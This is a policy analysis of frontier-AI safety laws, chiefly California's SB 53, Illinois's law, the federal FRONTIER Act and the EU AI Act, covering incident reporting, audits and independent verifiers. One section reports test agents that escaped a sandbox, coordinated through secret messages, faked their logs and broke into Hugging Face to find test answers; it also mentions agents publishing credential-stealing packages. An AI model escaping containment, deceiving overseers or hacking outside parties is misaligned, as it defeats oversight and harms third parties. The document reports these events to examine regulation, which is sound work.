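Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, has the same maximum penalties as New York's law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It also has a 72-hour deadline, as Particle News reported when the bill passed. The main difference is that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this duty as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The audit and framework requirements start on 1 January 2028,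 a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Even then, an auditor can only confirm that the developer kept its promises, however weak they are.

### What a court can do with a promise

Suppose a developer's framework says that outside biologists will test every new model for at least two weeks before release, and the developer releases one after three days. A court can find a violation from the dates alone, without knowing how dangerous the model was or whether two weeks was the right length. Holding developers to their own frameworks also suits a field with no agreed tests, because each company can commit to the tests it understands best and replace them when they go out of date.

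The law's weakness is that it penalises a developer for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one. If the same developer had instead promised to "consult outside experts where appropriate", it could have released the model after three days, or without consulting anyone. A company lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording, so the law gives even a careful developer a reason to promise less than it does in practice.

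A developer can also weaken a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official can reject the justification. On a literal reading, a company could change its framework on 1 June, release a model under the new version on 5 June and publish the change on 1 July. A court might well object that the company was breaking the version still on its website. Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by stating that no change takes effect until the company publishes it.

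SB 53 doesn't stop companies from weakening their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rates nine leading developers in its AI Safety Index. In the latest index, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 also doesn't make companies' frameworks comparable, so developers can keep using different thresholds for hacking.

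Even a fairly specific promise can be hard to enforce. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for hacking without applying the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A court settling the dispute would have to interpret a document that the defendant wrote and is free to rewrite. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could put the same rule into a disclosure law.

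### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. To measure that ability accurately, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

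The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing.

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

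SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and the attack clearly doesn't fit three of them, even though it seems an obvious thing to report to the government. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, not including any fall in a company's share price. The attack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did damage on that scale.

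The remaining definition covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Agents that fake their logs seem to fit. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED makes the exclusion sound broader than it is when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

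OpenAI's better argument would be that the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Its lawyer could say that agents trying to cheat on a test were nowhere near killing 50 people. A prosecutor could answer that agents able to hide from their developer and break into another company had demonstrated the abilities that a catastrophe would require. Under SB 53, courts must also construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the prosecutor.

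At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The drafters left the gap in the definition deliberately. The later Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". SB 53's whistleblower chapter counts a theft of model weights that causes only property damage, so the drafters had wider wording available.

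### A definition that would have covered it

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a set of analyses from the Institute for Law and AI, also proposes fixes to SB 53. Certain events would be reportable whenever they occur, even if no one is harmed, including theft of unreleased weights, a model evading its developer's controls, and a cyberattack a model carries out on its own. An engineer can tell whether an agent has left its sandbox, but can't say with much confidence whether the escape "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

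LawAI would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. SB 53 covers incidents only if they involve a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information doesn't show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. If it didn't, SB 53 required no report about that model.

Another problem is that the 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring reports less. OpenAI detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, but learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had stopped it. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It would also require them to report near misses, though its test for these depends partly on what the developer itself considers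 important.

*Executive Order N-9-26*, which California Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, asked officials to recommend a wider definition that covers the summer's incidents. Until the legislature adopts one, the state's statistics will be misleading. Newsom's office has referred to "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but Cal OES could correctly report zero incidents for the same period.

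### The EU's duty to report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office, although EU law may not have required it to. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. But lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out and never adapted the definition.

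Under that definition, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI finds that the attack could plausibly count only as harm to property, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Based on the law's text alone, OpenAI probably didn't have to report the attack.

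The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that also count "serious cybersecurity breaches". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. The guidelines' examples include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. LawAI argues that the phrase should cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the purpose of reporting is to inform regulators about emerging risks. This reading is sensible, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

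The Act is also harder to apply to internal models. It most clearly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. LawAI's argument therefore relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI released on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Even an indirect contribution can trigger the reporting duty, so Sol's involvement could be enough, and a useful report would then have to describe the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report anything to the AI Office.

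OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests that the uncertainty matters. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

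The table applies the main definitions to the Hugging Face attack.

| Law or bill | Closest category | Was the attack reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Model deceives its developer and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | State officials said no, but a court could disagree |
| EU AI Act, text alone | Serious harm to property | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, read with the Commission's guidelines | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably yes |
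| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Incident that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Arguable |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Loss of control, or deception of the developer | Probably yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Model pursues a goal its developer did not intend | Unclear, because the bill excludes "structured testing" |

New York and Illinois modelled their laws largely on SB 53, so the result there would probably be the same as in California. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, which describes the attack well. But the incident also had to increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument as under SB 53.

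### Other ways to hold a developer to account

Besides incident reports, SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. If OpenAI's framework made a definite promise about this risk and the company broke it, the company violated the law even though the attack itself was not reportable. Whether the state can prove such a violation depends on how definite the promise was.

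California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

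The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those two laws are general and predate frontier AI by many decades. A nuisance case depends largely on whether the defendant interfered unreasonably with the public's rights, so the court may have to judge OpenAI's precautions by the kind of open-ended standard that SB 53 was designed to avoid. It will, however, have the record of a real attack to help it decide.

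Published promises could still matter in this case. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. Prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with the safeguards it has described in public, whichever statute they use. The unfair-competition law also covers any unlawful business practice, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under that law.

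### A first layer, or a substitute for standards?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that disclosure lets legislators learn which safeguards work while companies, which have more expertise, design their own. The report also says that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California must ensure developers report enough about serious incidents. On this view, the Hugging Face attack exposed a badly drafted definition, which the legislature can replace without giving up on disclosure.

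That defence would be stronger if SB 53 included more of the verification that the report's title refers to. The law does not require an audit, and LawAI points out that it does not authorise Cal OES to demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. The confidential summaries on internal use cover only the assessments that a developer chooses to make, so a company can reduce what it reports to the state by doing fewer assessments.

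The public knows about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. An auditor with a legal right of access wouldn't have to accept such terms. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists access requirements among the audit provisions in Illinois's law, but the first audits are more than a year away.

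Critics' deeper objection is that a disclosure law lets each company set its own standard and then treats the company as compliant for meeting it. A better definition of an incident would not change that. If OpenAI had filed a full report within 15 days, Cal OES would have known about the attack sooner, but SB 53 would have given the agency no power to order better containment before the next test.

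The events of 2026 mostly support the critics. SB 53 did produce documents of some value, which watchdogs could read and quote. But the law gives the state no way to turn what it learns into requirements, and officials read it as not requiring anyone to report the incident that changed politicians' minds. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, afterwards called for strengthening SB 53.

Newsom has moved in the same direction. In November his administration recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).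 Xavier Becerra, elected to succeed him, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December, so SB 53 had not changed at the start of the month.

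## What happens when lawmakers leave the details to others?

Newsom's administration wants California to set baseline standards for AI companies. Legislators rarely have the expertise to write such standards, so they usually delegate the task. In the 1970 Clean Air Act, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air pollution limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and left the numbers to the agency. The EPA set an annual limit for fine particles of 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, then lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024 as evidence of harm accumulated, without needing a new statute each time.

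Leaving the details to an agency also seems to suit frontier AI, because tests for it go out of date quickly. But an agency can fill in the details only if it has the legal power and enough people who understand the subject. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made that power harder to establish, and the FRONTIER Act does very little to provide the people.

### What US courts expect from a grant of power

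For 40 years, if a statute was ambiguous, US courts accepted a federal agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable. Lawyers called this Chevron deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The statute in that case let the government require fishing boats to carry observers, and the fisheries agency had ordered some herring boats to pay for theirs, at up to about $710 a day. The statute provided for such payments in a few other fisheries but did not mention herring. Lower courts had deferred to the agency, and the Supreme Court sent the case back.

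An AI law that relied on outside verifiers without specifying who pays them would be open to the same lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring the developer to "retain" the verifier.

Congress can still give an agency wide discretion if it does so openly. According to the *Loper Bright* judgment, a statute may authorise an agency to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, and may use flexible words such as "reasonable". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within that authority and had sensible reasons for its decision.

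Courts are stricter when an agency claims a very large power. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions in much of the country to stop displaced tenants from spreading the virus. It relied on a 1944 law that authorises regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease between states, and then lists measures such as inspection, fumigation and pest extermination. In August 2021 the Supreme Court blocked the ban, because Congress must clearly authorise an agency to exercise powers of such economic and political significance. The court first called this rule the major questions doctrine the following year, in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

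Here are two ways to give an official power over frontier AI:

1. "The Under Secretary may issue such regulations as are necessary to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier models."
2. "The Under Secretary shall by regulation specify the capability evaluations that a large frontier developer must complete before deploying a frontier model, and shall prohibit deployment of a model whose results exceed a specified level until the developer has applied specified safeguards."

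Suppose the Under Secretary issues a rule based on a test in which novices try to plan how to grow a pathogen. If a model raises their success rate by more than 20 percentage points, its developer may not release it without a filter that blocks requests for help with this. Suppose a developer then sues over the rule.

Under the first clause, the company argues that "necessary to reduce catastrophic risk" could mean almost anything, and that Congress would have said so explicitly if it had wanted an official to keep products worth billions of dollars off the market. Before 2024 the Under Secretary could have asked for deference, but now the judge interprets the clause herself, and the eviction case gives her a reason to read it narrowly. The rule might survive, since blocking a dangerous release is much closer to the purpose of an AI safety law than banning evictions was to fumigation, but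 neither side could be confident of the result.

Under the second clause, the company can hardly deny that the Under Secretary may set a test and a limit, so it has to argue that this test is poor or that 20 points is arbitrary. Judges defer much more to agencies on these questions, and *Loper Bright* did not change that. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency is making predictions at the frontiers of science. The Under Secretary would still have to produce evidence for the 20 points, which is difficult because AI risk is hard to measure.

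The explicit clause also leaves out internal use, since it covers only deployment. A drafter could list more powers and add a general one at the end, but judges tend to read a general power in light of the specific ones listed before it, as they did in the fumigation case.

Officials can avoid these disputes by acting without a statute. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, which the Trump administration set up under a framework it had not published by mid-October. It was not even clear which models the framework covered. Officials can change such an arrangement quickly, which suits a fast-changing technology, but outsiders cannot check what it requires, and the next administration can drop it.

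### How long a rule takes

A US agency that wants to make a binding rule normally publishes a draft, invites comments, responds to the significant ones and then publishes a final version. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. At the average pace, a rule begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would be finished in late 2026.

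The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations:

- minimum requirements for developers' frontier AI frameworks
- rules for licensing and overseeing independent verification organisations (IVOs)
- criteria for when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties

In the same 180 days, the Under Secretary must set up confidential channels for reports on critical safety incidents and catastrophic risk. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule and another 90 to review the final version. With a typical comment period of 60 days, that comes to 240 days, before anyone has written a word or read a comment. The reviews can go faster, and an agency with a good enough reason can skip the comments altogether. But a company finds it easier to overturn a rushed rule, because it can argue that the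 agency ignored its objections. (The Commerce Department could tighten its chip export controls within a week because export rules are exempt from this procedure.)

If an agency misses a deadline in a statute, a court can order it to act, though judges usually just set a later date. Some of the FRONTIER Act would still work without the agency's regulations. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, but each framework would only have to cover the subjects listed in the statute, and a vague paragraph on each might be enough to comply.

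To keep the EPA from stalling, Congress in 1984 gave it a series of deadlines for setting treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed one, it became illegal to bury that waste at all, so the waste companies wanted the standards as much as environmentalists did. An AI law could include a similar fallback. For example, until the Under Secretary issues the first regulations, no large developer could release a new frontier model unless an outside evaluator had tested its ability to help with biological weapons and to hack. Developers would have a reason to help the Under Secretary finish on time.

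### An office created in one definition

The bill Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House gives nearly all of this work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A single sentence in the bill's list of definitions creates the post and has the Secretary of Commerce appoint someone to it. The sponsors' summary, from Lori Trahan's office (2026), describes "a new officer". The bill has no section establishing an office, authorises no money and grants no special power to hire experts. The Under Secretary can charge large developers a registration fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registration.

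The sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, was more generous. It gave the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would have had $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, fees from verifiers and large developers, and permission to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, including computing time, $100 million would pay for 200. Congress could still fund the new office through an annual spending bill, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't commit it to do so.

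The Under Secretary's appointment is unusual too. The Secretary of Commerce would make it, whereas the President nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. This is probably lawful, because the Constitution allows Congress to let the head of a department appoint officers who work under his supervision. But senators would never publicly question the person who decides what every frontier AI framework must contain.

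Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, mainly because it keeps technical standards out of the statute. He expects any criteria that fit today's models to become misleading or irrelevant, and thinks that in future the model itself may not be the right thing to regulate. Congress could later replace the few clauses that depend on today's technology and leave the rest of the system in place. Other specialists also like the bill. King quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", although Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had judged its predecessor, the June draft, harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

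King is right about the statute, but a flexible law depends more on a capable office than a rigid law does. If Congress wrote a particular test into the law, a small staff could check whether companies had run it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the staff would have to decide what a good test is, judge other people's proposals for one and revise their decision every year. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI and argues that it can supply trusted methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. That division could work well, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, so it wouldn't require the new Under Secretary to use CAISI's methods or require CAISI to help.

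Congress knows how to write an office into law. A 2024 Senate bill, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, included a section that would establish an AI Safety Review Office. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte that would put CAISI itself into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A version from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department 60 days to set up a renamed Center for AI Security and Innovation.

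### Verifiers that propose their own methods

The FRONTIER Act delegates some of the hardest questions twice, first to the Under Secretary and then to the IVOs. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under that proposal, the government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to reach them.

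An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it would use to assess a developer, how it would keep them up to date, how it would decide on corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. The bill defines acceptable mitigation by weighing a model's benefits against its risks.

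Each very large developer then picks a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If the IVO recommends changes, the developer responds, and the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is enough. The IVO also has seven days to report any new information that overturns an earlier finding.

This is a sensible way to cope with immature science. If one IVO tries to draw out dangerous capabilities and another studies a model's internal workings, officials can compare their findings. An IVO can also change its methods much faster than an agency can change a rule, and the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if technology has made those methods obsolete.

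The licensing decision is the difficult part. No existing method can ensure that a frontier model's risk is acceptable, so a cautious Under Secretary who read "ensure" literally might not license anyone. Developers would then never have to hire an IVO, because their deadline is counted from the day the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. Suppose a new Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027. The licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first IVO got its licence on 1 March 2028, developers would have until 1 March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until 1 September 2029. A drafter could lower the licensing standard to the best available methods and set a deadline for the Under Secretary to license the first applicant that meets it.

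Even a damning report might not lead a developer to change anything. The bill penalises a very large developer that fails to hire an IVO, refuses it access or misleads the Under Secretary in its response, but not one that declines to make the recommended fixes. The IVO would record its disapproval and the developer would publish a redacted version of the report, but officials could order the fixes only if the risk was imminent enough for an emergency order.

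The Under Secretary might try to fill this gap by regulation. The bill calls for rules that include "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which the Under Secretary could read as a power to make developers fix their models. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs, right beside the loss of an IVO's licence, so a developer would answer that it refers to corrective action by the IVO. Before *Loper Bright*, a court might have deferred to the Under Secretary, but now the developer would probably win.

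On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would set up an Office of AI Security, allow corrective orders and guarantee access for evaluators.

The most valuable of these changes would be a clear power to issue corrective orders, which would let officials require a fix without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also be more likely to survive a court challenge than making an IVO's recommendations binding. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest, because Congress had given public power to private parties with interests of their own. In 2025 the court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund, because the company only advised and a federal agency made the decisions. Corrective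 orders would fit the 2025 ruling, because an official would decide whether to issue one after reading the IVO's report.

The July bill entitles an IVO to access any records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for its work, but the developer can impose security protocols and dispute what is necessary. A firmer guarantee of access would end those disputes sooner. An Office of AI Security would give Congress a specific body to fund, but the office would still need the money and hiring powers that the July bill left out.

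### Independence and the missing market

Developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. King expects competition to keep the IVOs honest, because no developer wants one that is known for being slow or incompetent, or that charges too much. Those concerns favour a fast, skilled and cheap verifier, but not a strict one. In his account, the threat that the Commerce Department will revoke an IVO's licence for biased or shoddy work protects the public, but that depends on the same small office noticing such work.

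Accounting has long had this problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it more than the audit fee. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors and banned them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

Changing who pays the auditor can help a great deal. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid the fee from a central pool and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

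The FRONTIER Act could copy that scheme by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill would need new wording, because a court would probably read a developer's duty to "retain" an IVO as letting the developer choose one. The bill is firmer about conflicts of interest in the annual audit, even though that audit is simpler and only checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The bill itself bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids any payment that depends on the result. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

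The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits if a model they have assessed causes a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim has to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since a firm with 50 employees could never pay for a mass-casualty event and no insurer would cover it. But under the bill, a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence. Liability capped at several years of an IVO's fees would keep some financial pressure on it without scaring every applicant away.

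A competitive market may not appear. Fathom, a group that backs the bill, welcomes it as a way to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers", but only a few organisations, several of them small non-profits, can now test frontier models in depth, and only a handful of developers are big enough to need an IVO. If there were six developers and three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients on average and could lose half its income by upsetting one. A laboratory that certifies toasters for hundreds of manufacturers is under much less pressure from any one of them.

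Staff would be scarce too. King hopes that former engineers from the leading AI companies will join IVOs, but many of them own shares in their old employers, and the bill requires independence from the whole industry. A strict rule on shareholdings would exclude some of the best-qualified people, while a lax one would undermine the assessments. The bill would at least keep Congress informed by having the GAO report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes this as a lesson learned from finance.

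In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that a government body license private organisations to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. Ball objects that under liability law, juries invent the standard of care after the event, and different juries may invent different ones. Under his scheme, developers would know beforehand what they had to do, and legislatures would not have to write the standards.

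The weakness is that a certificate from a lenient organisation protects a developer just as well as one from a strict organisation. If the developer expects misuse of its models to cost it $2 billion in damages, either certificate is worth up to $2 billion to it. Ball answers that the government could revoke a careless certifier's licence, and its clients would then lose their protection. This threat is a real deterrent, but an official might hesitate to carry it out if doing so exposed half the industry to lawsuits on the same day.

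Victims would also lose the right to sue the company most able to pay. Congress faced a similar trade-off with childhood vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. It limited the lawsuits and set up a compensation fund, financed by a small tax on each dose. Ball's proposal would be fairer with a similar fund, though the tax would have to be large to pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

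### The European route

The EU's AI Act also leaves the details to others, but in a different order. In broad terms, it requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice supplies most of the detail until European standards bodies write formal technical standards to replace it.

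| Stage | Began | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The Commission proposed it in April 2021 | In force in August 2024 |
| Code of Practice | Drafting began in September 2024 | Published in July 2025, about two months late |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Applied from August 2025 | The Commission could impose fines from August 2026 |
| Standards for high-risk AI systems | The Commission requested them in May 2023 | Missed the deadline of April 2025 |

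Independent experts wrote the Code in just over nine months. Nearly 1,000 people took part, including developers, academics and campaigners, and the experts published three drafts for comment before the final version.

The safety chapter is much more specific than the Act. A developer that signs it must always assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Act requires the developer to report serious incidents, and the Code sets deadlines of two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity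 breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms.

In nine months, the experts did not settle how much risk is acceptable, and they got no further than legislators have. Instead, each developer defines its own risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and explains why the remaining risk is tolerable.

Companies don't have to sign the Code, and Meta refused to. Signing makes compliance easier to prove, while a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the AI Office that it meets the Act's duties in some other way. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €3 billion, so even a company that dislikes the Code has a reason to follow most of it.

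The United States could borrow parts of this method. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 lets an agency draft a rule with the people it will affect, though the agency must still publish the draft for comment. Congress could also write into the statute a presumption that a developer following an approved code complies. Without that provision, a court applying *Loper Bright* would give an agency's endorsement of a code only as much weight as the court found persuasive.

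Technical standards have gone much worse in Europe. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their committees work by consensus and rely largely on volunteers from industry, and they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depended on the standards by up to 16 months, partly because companies had no standards to follow. Those standards were for ordinary software whose faults are fairly well known. Committees working on frontier models would have less evidence to work from, and if a law's safety duties depended on their standards, it could go unenforced for years.

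## In what order should safeguards be introduced?

Europe's missing standards are partly a problem of order, because the EU set dates for duties before anyone had written the standards they depended on. A country with no safeguards has more steps to put in order. To write a safety standard, officials need evidence about what models can do and which precautions work. Companies hold most of that evidence, and a reluctant company will give officials access only if a law requires it. But many legislators want to see the evidence before they vote for that law. While they wait, the models improve and the evidence they do have goes out of date.

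In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty, which scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, too much depends on it for them to change it easily. He mentions an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood exhaust fumes and congestion, planners had built cities around the car.

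Lawmakers may have only months between learning what a frontier model can do and losing the chance to change much, whereas they had decades with cars. Developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training it, and nobody can recall its weights once the public has them.

### What each measure needs first

| Measure | What has to exist first |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | A definition of an incident, and an office to receive the reports |
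| Government testing | Access to the models, and staff who can test them |
| Compliance audits | A framework with definite promises in it, and competent auditors |
| Assessments of adequacy | A method for judging whether safeguards are good enough |
| Approval before release | A pass mark, and a body with the power to refuse |

Legislators want evidence before they pass a law, but gathering it requires a law. They can get around this by first giving officials the right to run tests, which they can do without knowing which test reveals a dangerous capability. They would need to know much more to set a pass mark.

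METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far access goes without a legal right to it. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave legislators with METR's conclusions and little means of checking them. An official with a legal right of access could have read all the evidence in confidence.

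The FRONTIER Act gets some of these dependencies wrong. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer has one year after enactment both to publish its framework and to hire the auditor who will check whether it followed that framework. If a developer does both on the last day, its auditor will have nothing to audit yet. A drafter could easily fix this by starting the audits six months or a year after the frameworks are due.

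Auditors also need standards to audit against. The bill requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", but none exist for frontier AI. Illinois's law has nearly the same wording. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the wording is too vague to produce a working system in Illinois, because the law doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to write rules for auditors. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write such rules for IVOs, the licensed verifiers, but not for the compliance auditors.

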